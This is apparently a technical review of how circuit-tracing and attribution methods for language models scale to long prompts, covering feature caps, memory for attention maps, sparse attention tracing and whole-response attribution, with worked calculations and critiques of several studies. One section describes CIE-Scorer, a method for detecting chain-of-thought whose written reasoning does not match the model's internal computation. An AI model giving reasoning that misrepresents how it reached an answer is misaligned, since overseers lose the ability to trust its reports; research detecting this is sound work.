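An attribution graph for a long prompt can have hundreds of thousands of nodes, too many for current open-source tools to trace in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore cap the number of features, trace only selected tokens, or skip long prompts. The circuit-tracer library stops at 7,500 features by default. That covers every feature in a 75-token prompt if 100 are active at each token, but only four tokens with the transcoders used in one recent study. Published run times range from about 9 seconds to 20 minutes of GPU time per prompt, but they come from different models, prompts and node types. Most published graphs are also for short prompts, so success rates based on them may not hold for long ones.

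### The circuit-tracer library

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that builds attribution graphs with Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm, displays them in a browser, and lets researchers change features to test an explanation. At its release, the library worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools.

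In one demonstration, tracing the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B revealed features for Texas. Suppressing these features and amplifying features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the model's most likely answer from Austin to Sacramento. The prompt has 11 tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence token.

Hanna and colleagues warn that long prompts slow tracing and make the matrix of edges "prohibitively large". The *circuit-tracer* library has several settings for dealing with this. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists their default values for version 0.5.0, which comes from a fork of the original project.

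The most important setting is the cap of 7,500 feature nodes. The software runs backward passes in batches of 256, so reaching the cap takes 30 batches. An offloading option, off by default, moves parts of the model to CPU memory or disk while the GPU isn't using them. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library can also keep their decoder vectors on disk and load them only when required.

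Of these settings, only the cap reduces the number of backward passes. Offloading saves memory but takes more time, and batching does the opposite. In a model of width 2,560, storing the gradients for 256 targets at one layer, at 2 bytes per number, takes 1.3 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 13 gigabytes for 10,000. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 for larger models, so long prompts may require smaller batches.

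### What 7,500 features cover

The share of a prompt that the cap covers depends on how many features are active at each position. The table applies the default cap to four such counts. The first and third are the averages that Ameisen and colleagues measured for their cross-layer transcoders, and the second is only an illustration. The fourth is the maximum for the Gemma-3-4B transcoders that Yang, Xiong and colleagues trained to study how a model processes images (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026).

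| Active features per position | Longest prompt fully covered | Share covered at 64 tokens | Share covered at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 (18-layer research model) | 85 tokens | 100% | 8.5% |
| 100 (illustration) | 75 tokens | 100% | 7.5% |
| 235 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 31 tokens | 50% | 3.2% |
| 1,632 (Gemma-3-4B) | 4 tokens | 7.2% | 0.5% |

The Gemma-3-4B count is high because each of the model's 34 layers has its own transcoder, with up to 48 active features at every position. Hanna and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs but are harder to train. Most ready-made transcoders for their library are per-layer, so 100 features per position may be far too low an estimate for its users.

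Low coverage doesn't necessarily make a graph wrong, because a few thousand features may carry nearly all the influence. A researcher can't confirm this from the capped graph alone, but could double the cap and check whether the main paths change. That roughly doubles the number of backward passes, which is still far fewer than a full graph needs on a long prompt.

The cap also changes what the 80 per cent pruning threshold means. If the graph contains only 2 per cent of the active features, the nodes that remain after pruning don't necessarily account for 80 per cent of the influence of all active features.

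### Twenty minutes for an image and nine seconds for a sum

Yang and colleagues ran circuit-tracer on Gemma-3-4B with the 7,500-feature cap. Computing the graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. The text was short, but the model represents each image as 256 tokens. Each position can have up to 1,632 active features, so the image alone can have up to 417,792. At that maximum, the cap covers 1.8 per cent of the image's active features.

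If the run reached its cap, it took about 0.16 seconds per feature. At that rate, tracing all 417,792 features would take almost 19 hours, and a full edge matrix at 4 bytes per entry would take about 700 gigabytes. Image tokens in this model can also attend to later image tokens, so later image positions may influence earlier ones, which causal attention prevents in text.

After pruning, Yang and colleagues usually had fewer than 2,000 features left in a graph. To interpret these features, they collected the images and texts that activated each one most strongly. For a graph with about 1,000 features, this took 20 GPU-hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph. For some text models, researchers can avoid most of this work by looking up examples that others have already computed.

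*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much shorter time. Its method automatically traces circuits, groups their nodes and describes the groups in words. Tracing 10,000 prompts from an addition task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about six hours on four H100 GPUs, which is about 24 GPU-hours, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt.

| Study | Model | Input | Nodes | GPU time per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
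| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | One image and a short text | Up to 7,500 transcoder features | 20 minutes |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | An addition problem | MLP neurons above a threshold | 8.6 seconds |

The two runs differ in more than software, so the 140-fold difference doesn't show that ADAG's software is 140 times faster. The model in the second row is twice as large, but an addition problem is much shorter than 256 image tokens. The two methods also choose their nodes differently. ADAG runs a backward pass from the sum of the five highest logits, using RelP's modified rules. It keeps only the neurons whose attribution exceeds a threshold, by default 0.5 per cent of that sum, and then computes the edges between them. Circuit-tracer may run thousands of backward passes before pruning the graph to a similar size.

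Prompt length may also affect graph size differently under ADAG's threshold than under a fixed cap. Suppose a neuron contributes 1 per cent of the output at one position in a short prompt. If that contribution is spread evenly over ten positions in a longer prompt, each position contributes 0.1 per cent and ADAG drops all ten. The graph can stay small on a long prompt because ADAG discards effects that are spread out.

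Arora and colleagues made their code faster mainly by combining backward passes, removing unnecessary waits between processors, and tracing four prompts at once on each GPU. These changes reduce the time per graph, but they don't change how the computation grows with prompt length. To measure that growth, a researcher would have to time one program on one model with prompts of several lengths and record the number of active features each time.

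### Tracing only some of the tokens

Another approach is to leave out most positions before tracing. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, did this to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. For each sentence of the reasoning, their method, CIE-Scorer, works in four steps:

1. Remove the tokens with the lowest entropy, which are those the model was most certain about when it wrote them.
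2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence and the model's later predictions change.
3. Select a fixed number of tokens that combine large changes with high entropy.
4. Trace a graph from the last selected token, using only features at the selected positions as sources.

CRV, the comparison method, traces all token positions. On one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, it ran out of memory on two of four sets of reasoning traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CIE-Scorer processed all four. It traced 62 to 69 per cent fewer tokens and reduced peak memory by 48 to 55 per cent. On the two sets that CRV could process, CIE-Scorer took 68 and 47 per cent less time.

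Memory use fell by a smaller proportion than the size of a full edge matrix would. Keeping a third of the positions leaves about a ninth of the possible feature pairs, so memory use would fall by close to 90 per cent if that matrix took up most of it. The model and its transcoders probably account for much of the difference, because they take up the same amount of memory however many tokens the software traces. Step 2 also adds computation, because the model has to generate new text for every candidate token.

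CIE-Scorer detected unfaithful reasoning more accurately than CRV, scoring 78 per cent against CRV's 68 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The two methods also analyse their graphs differently, so this result doesn't show that CIE-Scorer's graphs are as complete as CRV's. When Shen and colleagues removed the neural network that encodes the graphs, CIE-Scorer's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 67 per cent, slightly below CRV's. Most of the gain may therefore come from the better way CIE-Scorer classifies its graphs.

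Selecting tokens by entropy could remove important ones. When a model writes "17 + 25 = 42" with both numbers given in the question, the tokens "17" and "25" may have near-zero entropy, but the answer depends on them. The restriction in step 4 also excludes features in the question and in earlier sentences as sources, so the graph can't show that a number came from the question.

Such distant sources seem to be common. Arora and colleagues measured which input tokens explained the activations of a random sample of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The preceding eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, tokens further back explained more. They had cut the documents to 128 tokens, so the test couldn't detect influence from further away.

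### Merging copies of a feature

A feature is often active at many positions, and a standard attribution graph has a separate node for each one. Merging these nodes leaves one per feature and adds up the edges between features. DifFRACT, a circuit-tracing method for a diffusion model (a kind of model often used to generate images), reduces a graph from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000 in this way. This cuts the number of possible pairs of nodes from about 50 million to about 500,000.

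Merged graphs should also grow more slowly with prompt length, because features that were active on the first page add no new nodes when they recur on the second. How much this saves depends on how often features repeat. Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features in the same graph, and note that 256 image tokens may explain no more than a single text token. Text may have less repetition, so DifFRACT's tenfold reduction may not carry over to language models.

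If the software merges copies after tracing, it saves no backward passes, but it could save some by merging the targets first. With attention and normalisation frozen, the model is linear between features, so one backward pass from all copies of a target gives the sum of their separate edges. In a graph like DifFRACT's, this would take 1,000 passes instead of 10,000, though each pass would still cover the whole input.

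Merging loses track of where each effect occurs. Suppose feature A at position 5 activates feature B at position 9, but that copy of B has no effect on the output. Another copy of B, at position 40, does affect the output, but A has no influence on it. The merged graph shows a path from A through B to the output, although no such path exists in the model. Positive and negative edges can also cancel when the software adds them up. Merging only the copies within a labelled span would reduce both problems.

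DifFRACT later prunes the merged graph, which introduces a separate error. An error measured after both steps doesn't show how much of it came from merging.

### Skipped prompts

Some researchers avoid large graphs by skipping long prompts. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs to predict whether each line of code written by Gemma-2-2B was correct. The study ran circuit-tracer on a single GPU, with a cap of 8,192 features and batches of 64, and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters, or roughly 140 to 180 tokens at three to four characters per token.

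He and colleagues trained a classifier on measurements of the graphs, such as the number of active features and the density of connections. On Python code, its area under the ROC curve was 0.80, while methods based on the model's output probabilities stayed close to the chance level of 0.5. They report that the classifier's score rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, and conclude that their method becomes more reliable on more complex code.

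The length limit makes that conclusion doubtful. In the example from He et al., a binary search function, the lines average about 26 characters. At that rate, 550 characters hold about 21 lines, with no room for the task description. If the limit applied to this comparison and the prompts included the code written so far, either the 30-line programs had unusually short lines or their last lines were missing from the test. He et al. don't report how many prompts they skipped.

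The code labels are another problem. The paper counts the first line that breaks the task's requirements, and every line after it, as incorrect. Incorrect lines therefore tend to come late in a program, where the prompt is longer and has more active features. A classifier that receives the number of active features could score above chance just by detecting how far into the program it is. Longer programs would make this easier, which could also explain part of the rise in the score. A baseline that uses only the line number or prompt length would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

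Online tools also limit prompt length. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced that visitors to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, could generate graphs for Qwen3-4B without running code. The site initially accepted prompts of up to 64 tokens, and Lin planned to raise this limit after reducing memory use. The display was crowded even with prompts this short, so he added a wider, scrolling view for graphs of more than 16 tokens.

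Skipping prompts can make a method look better or worse than it is. If a method succeeds on 80 per cent of the prompts it traces but skips 30 per cent of the full set, its success rate on the full set could be anywhere from 56 per cent (if it would fail on every skipped prompt) to 86 per cent (if it would succeed on all of them). Reporting the number of skipped prompts lets readers calculate this range, and tracing even a small random sample of them would narrow it.

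## Prompts of ten thousand tokens and more: memory and sparse attention tracing

On prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, researchers often run out of memory before they run out of time. An attention map holds the weights one attention head gives from every position to every other, so it has T × T entries and takes 20 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Current software can run a model on such a prompt because it never stores the maps, but methods that read or change attention weights lose this memory saving. Sparse attention tracing searches for the strongest links instead of storing them all. In tests on prompts of up to about 20,000 tokens, it removed 90 to 99 per cent of links and the model still produced the same next two tokens. These tests show that the remaining links are enough to produce those tokens, but they don't show what each link does. Newer methods trace a whole response back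 to the prompt in a few passes, though most of their tests use prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

### 5.44 terabytes of attention maps

Each entry takes two bytes in the 16-bit format that most models use, so one map takes 2T² bytes. The table applies this to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers and eight heads per layer, and therefore 272 maps.

| Prompt length (tokens) | One map | All 272 maps |
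|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 megabytes | 544 megabytes |
| 10,000 | 200 megabytes | 54 gigabytes |
| 100,000 | 20 gigabytes | 5.44 terabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 2 terabytes | 544 terabytes |

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) also gives 20 gigabytes for one attention map at 100,000 tokens, but it puts the total for Gemma 3 4B at 3.84 terabytes. The paper's figures (34 layers × 8 heads × 20 gigabytes) multiply to 5.44 terabytes. The lower total would be correct for a model with 24 layers.

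Both totals assume that the software stores every entry. Causal attention leaves half of each map empty, so storing only the other half would take 2.72 terabytes. Rosser and colleagues also list Gemma 3 among the models that use sliding windows, in which a head attends only to nearby tokens. The maps of those heads are nearly empty on a long prompt.

The keys and values take far less space than the maps, because they grow only in proportion to T. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 64 gigabytes for them at a context of 256,000 tokens, in a model where groups of four heads share keys and values.

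### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, an algorithm from 2022, computes the same attention output without storing the full attention map. It takes a block of queries and a block of keys, calculates their scores, adds the weighted values to a running total, and discards the scores. The softmax needs a sum over all keys, so FlashAttention keeps a running sum for each query and rescales the total whenever a larger score appears. With blocks of 128 queries and 128 keys, it holds 16,384 scores at a time instead of the 10 billion in a full map for 100,000 tokens. Memory grows linearly with T, but the number of operations still grows as T².

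This leaves no attention map for an interpretability tool to read. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested which internal values its software could capture from a running model. The software could capture queries, keys, values, head outputs, MLP activations and the residual stream, but not attention scores or weights, which would require changes to the FlashAttention code.

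Patching a head's output or a neuron works with FlashAttention, and so does patching a query or key before the attention step. Methods that use the attention weights themselves must either store them or recompute them block by block from the queries and keys, which takes specially written code. Attribution graphs are one example, because they freeze the attention weights at their original values. The query–key fix in AtP* is another, because it needs both the attention weights and their gradients.

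A researcher who needs only the attention weights at the last position can avoid the problem. These weights form one row of each map, so all 272 rows for Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens take 54 megabytes.

### Activations for the backward pass

Gradient methods need more memory than a forward pass even with FlashAttention. A forward pass can discard a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. In a model of Chinchilla's shape, the neuron activations alone take 5.2 megabytes per token, which is 5.4 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens and 524 gigabytes for 100,000. AtP needs two prompts, so storing the activations for both would take twice as much.

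The usual remedy is to store only the residual stream at the start of each layer and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. This reduces storage to 131 gigabytes per prompt at 100,000 tokens. Recomputing the activations of both prompts adds about two forward passes to the four that AtP already needs. Memory can also be tight with small models. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) reports processing one example at a time on GPT-2 medium and large because patching used so much memory.

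Training uses the same kind of backward pass, so training studies give some idea of where the limit lies. *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-5.2, a large model whose MLPs are mostly divided into 256 "experts", on 32 H20 GPUs. Computing gradients through the full sequence worked at 32,000 tokens and ran out of memory at 2,097,152. The paper reports no lengths in between for this method, so the limit could be anywhere in that 64-fold range. Reducing memory use in the attention step moved the failure to the experts' trainable adapters, and reducing it there moved the failure to the experts' combined outputs.

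One training method processes the prompt without keeping anything for a backward pass, stores only the state that later tokens read, and computes gradients through the response alone. This made it possible to train with a prompt of 2,097,152 tokens, but it leaves out the part of the gradient that reflects how the model's parameters affect the response by changing the stored prompt state. That omission would make the method unsuitable for interpretability, because a backward pass that reached the stored keys and values could show which of them affect the answer but couldn't attribute their effect to the heads and neurons that produced them.

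Li and colleagues kept the full gradient. Their system processes the text in chunks and discards each chunk's activations after the forward pass. It then goes through the chunks in reverse, recomputing each one's activations just before they are needed. Only the keys, the values and their gradients must be kept throughout, and the system moves these to CPU memory. Each chunk attends to all earlier keys, so the chunks stay connected, unlike separate windows. With it, they could train Qwen2.5-7B on 4 million tokens with exact attention on a single H200 GPU.

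Qwen2.5-7B is much smaller than GLM-5.2, so the two results don't compare the systems fairly. But one system running out of memory doesn't mean gradients can't be computed at that length. The same schedule could in principle work for AtP, by scoring each chunk's nodes while their gradients are available and keeping only the highest scores. Li and colleagues didn't try this, and it would still take an enormous amount of computation at 4 million tokens.

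### Searching for the strongest links

Rosser and colleagues reduce the number of attention links instead. Their algorithm, Stream, adapts a method for running models faster, called Hierarchically Pruned Attention. It divides the prompt into blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and looks for the k key blocks that each query block attends to most strongly:

1. Divide the earlier text into k equal ranges.
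2. Split each range in half, which gives 2k candidates.
3. Score each candidate by the largest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in the candidate's first block.
4. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every range is a single block.

The number of rounds grows logarithmically with T and the number of query blocks grows linearly, so with k fixed the search takes O(T log T) time and O(T) memory. For k = 8 and 100,000 tokens, it scores about 192 key blocks for each query block, while an exhaustive search would score 1,563 on average. At 10,000 tokens the figures are 144 and 157, so the search scores only about 8% fewer blocks.

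Step 3 can discard relevant text. At 100,000 tokens with k = 8, each of the first candidates contains about 195 blocks, but the software scores it by its first block alone. If a crucial sentence lies in the middle of a candidate whose first block scores poorly, the search drops the sentence in the first round. The shortcut works best when neighbouring passages receive similar attention, which is doubtful for a single relevant sentence in unrelated text.

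The software uses a binary search to find the smallest k at which the model still produces two consecutive tokens of its original output. Each pass applies all the selected masks at once, so that each head attends only to its chosen blocks. The search takes about log₂ k passes, each less than twice as long as an ordinary one. Rosser and colleagues recommend leaving the first three layers unpruned because attention there is much less concentrated. In a 34-layer model, those layers would hold about 9 per cent of all links, so the pruning percentages below presumably describe only the pruned heads.

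Two tokens is a weak criterion for a reasoning trace of thousands. Rosser and colleagues defend it with a test in which the model usually reproduced its entire output at any larger k. That supports the choice of k for typical outputs, but if the two tokens are easy to guess, a mask that leaves out most of the reasoning could still pass.

### Reasoning traces and hidden needles

In their first test of Stream, Rosser and colleagues looked for "thought anchors", which are steps in a model's written reasoning that strongly influence what follows. They used solutions to mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, Stream removed 97 to 99 per cent of links and left the main peaks of attention visible.

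However, the peaks are hard to interpret. The strongest were on the problem statement and the final answer, which the researchers attribute to heads tending to attend to the start of any text and to nearby tokens. The heads that seemed to pick out thought anchors also changed with the length of the trace.

The second test used RULER, a benchmark in which the model must retrieve a "needle", such as a sentence giving a number, from a long text. Stream removed 90 to 96 per cent of links in Gemma 3 1B on prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, and the model still produced two tokens of the needle.

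These percentages also indicate whether k stays fixed as prompts get longer. Suppose the lowest percentage in each test is for the shortest prompt. In the reasoning test, each token keeps about 45 links at 3,000 tokens and 50 at 10,000, so the total grows in proportion to T. In the needle test, each token keeps about 50 links at 1,000 tokens and 400 at 20,000, so the total grows roughly as T to the power 1.7, much faster than O(T log T) suggests.

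When the researchers set the amount of pruning in advance instead of searching for k, retrieval failed above 8,000 tokens at some settings, mainly for needles near the end of the text. They attribute the failures to the fixed k. If k is eight, a query in the 10th block loses only two blocks, while a query in the 250th loses 242. It is unclear how heavily the failed runs were pruned, because the paper describes larger values of its pruning setting as removing more links, but under its formula larger values keep more.

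Training a model to use fewer attention links may work better than removing them afterwards. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a context window of 8,192 tokens used about 0.4 per cent of its attention links after such training. It retrieved hidden information about as accurately as a version with ordinary attention, scoring 91.9 against 91.8 per cent on one task and 92.2 against 92.5 on another. But a researcher would be explaining the retrained model, and the original may work differently. The paper calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

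### How blocks account for most of the memory saving

Rosser and colleagues report that Stream's masks used 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than full maps of the reasoning traces. Most of the saving comes from using blocks, because a block of 32 × 32 tokens covers 1,024 links and the software records its position with one number. Dividing the reported savings by 1,024 leaves a factor of 27 to 66 for pruning, which corresponds to removing 96 to 98 per cent of the blocks.

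Storing only the average weight in each block, without pruning, would also make each map 1,024 times smaller. For Gemma 3 4B at 100,000 tokens, all 272 averaged maps would take 5.3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. The software could build them block by block without storing a full map, although this would take time proportional to T². Up to 100,000 tokens, pruning is therefore more useful for saving time and making the maps readable than for saving memory. At a million tokens, the averaged maps would take 531 gigabytes, and pruning would become necessary.

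Both approaches lose detail within a block. If a 32-token block contains two names, neither the mask nor the average shows which one the head attended to.

### One joint removal of links

Rosser and colleagues state that Stream makes no causal claims. Its test is an intervention, but it is closer to a test of circuit faithfulness than to patching. It removes nearly all the links in one step and checks whether the model can still produce two tokens without them. The test doesn't measure the effect of any link that remains. Many do remain, since even one per cent of a causal attention map for 10,000 tokens is about 500,000 links per head.

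The search selects links by the match between queries and keys, which determines how much a head attends to a token but not what it copies from it. A head may attend strongly to the first token of a prompt and copy almost nothing. Removing links also changes the weights of those that remain. If a head gave half its attention to tokens that the mask removes, the remaining weights double.

One experiment comes closer to identifying the links that matter. On a 1,000-token prompt, retrieval succeeded with k = 6 and failed with k = 3. Subtracting the k = 3 masks from the k = 6 masks left the links present only in the successful run. These links seemed to carry the needle's information to the output along two routes. But the k = 6 mask adds about 84 blocks per head, and the experiment doesn't show how many of these the model needed.

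Stream could select blocks for exact tests, as AtP does for nodes. For a model with 272 heads and a 10,000-token prompt, removing each retained block in turn would take about 134,000 forward passes if Stream kept 1 per cent of blocks, compared with 13 million for all blocks. These tests would measure the effect of each retained block but wouldn't find important blocks that Stream had missed.

The method also doesn't analyze the MLPs. They run unchanged during the test, so a mask can show that information could have moved from the needle to a later token, but not what the model computed from it there.

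Rosser and colleagues describe their approach as the first designed for contexts of a million tokens, but the longest examples they show are about 20,000 tokens. Their memory measurements fit a straight line well (average R² of 0.93), while their running times fit T log T less closely (0.73). Extending either fit to a million tokens means extrapolating at least 50-fold beyond the examples shown.

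### Attributing a whole response

Most attribution methods explain one output token at a time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and explaining M of them takes M separate calculations, each covering the whole context of N tokens. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes FlashTrace, which explains all M tokens together.

In an attention head, source token j contributes its value vector vⱼ to target token i, multiplied by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. The vector is the same for every target, so the total contribution to a span of targets is

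vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The software adds up the weights first and then handles each vector once instead of M times. It scores a contribution z to the span's combined vector y by how much closer to zero y would be without it:

score = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in y. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. The score measures how much information a token passes on, but Pan and colleagues note that it isn't a direct causal effect.

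A further problem is that reasoning tokens receive most of the credit, because the answer depends mostly on the reasoning just before it. FlashTrace therefore repeats the calculation with the reasoning as the target, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received in the first round. If the first round gives 10 per cent of the credit to the prompt and 90 per cent to the reasoning, and the second gives 30 per cent of the reasoning's credit to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37 per cent.

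This second round made almost no difference in the test designed to measure it. Like RISE, a standard deletion test, it removes prompt tokens in order of their scores and averages the probability that the model still gives its original response. Lower values mean that the method found the important tokens sooner. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the result was 0.127 without the second round and 0.128 with it. A stricter variant improved only from 0.209 to 0.205.

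FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds to explain a 5,000-token response to a 100-token prompt on a machine with five A800 GPUs. The fastest alternative in that comparison, Information Flow Routes, took more than 38 minutes. FlashTrace's speed advantage depends on response length. On HotpotQA, where the model answers a question from several passages, 4,096-token prompts took 9.1 seconds with FlashTrace and 12.7 seconds with Information Flow Routes. AttnLRP, a gradient-like method, took 2.6 seconds but did much worse in the deletion test.

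The main accuracy tests use prompts of 1,024 tokens. On a task of following a variable through six assignments, FlashTrace ranked 66 per cent of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. FlashTrace's figure fell to 7.5 per cent when the model had to retrieve eight separate facts. Pan and colleagues warn that the method works poorly when the evidence is spread over many tokens.

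They also tested HotpotQA prompts and report that FlashTrace improved with length, because its deletion score fell from 0.036 at 2,048 tokens to 0.025 at 4,096. The score for Information Flow Routes fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.059 to 0.040. The longer prompts may simply have made the test easier, since each step deletes 5 per cent of the prompt, which is more text in a longer prompt and can remove more of the relevant text at once.

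Memory is again the obstacle to longer prompts. For Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens, FlashTrace used 35.4 gibibytes (GiB) when it stored the attention maps and 13.4 GiB when it recomputed them, but recomputing them took 42 per cent longer. If the 22 GiB difference comes from the maps, storing them for 10,000 tokens would take about 520 GiB.

### Dividing a measured effect among tokens

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on the prompt by masking the tokens under study. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once on the masked one, and measures the change in the log-probability of a fixed response. A single backward pass then divides this change among the masked tokens.

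DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, whereas AtP would use the gradient at one of them. This slope is the change in a function's output divided by the change in its input. In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, the slope is 0.352, and DeltaTrace recovers the full effect that AtP almost entirely missed. When two inputs to a multiplication change together, as attention weights and values do, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. The tokens' contributions therefore add up to the measured change.

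DeltaTrace's software recomputes attention in small blocks, as FlashAttention does, and activations one layer at a time. Its extra memory grows in proportion to T, while the attention work still grows as T². This makes the method a plausible candidate for very long prompts, but the main comparison reuses examples from the FlashTrace study, whose retrieval prompts have only about 1,000 tokens. In the deletion test, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks and worse on the three that require several keys at once.

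Contributions can add up to the correct total and still differ from the effect of masking each token alone. Suppose two sentences in a document both state the answer. Masking either one changes nothing, but masking both lowers the response's log-probability by 4. DeltaTrace might assign 2 to each sentence, whereas exact tests of one sentence at a time would give 0 for both. DeltaTrace's scores divide up the effect of masking both sentences, while the exact tests measure the effect of masking only one. This difference matters for long documents because they often repeat important facts.
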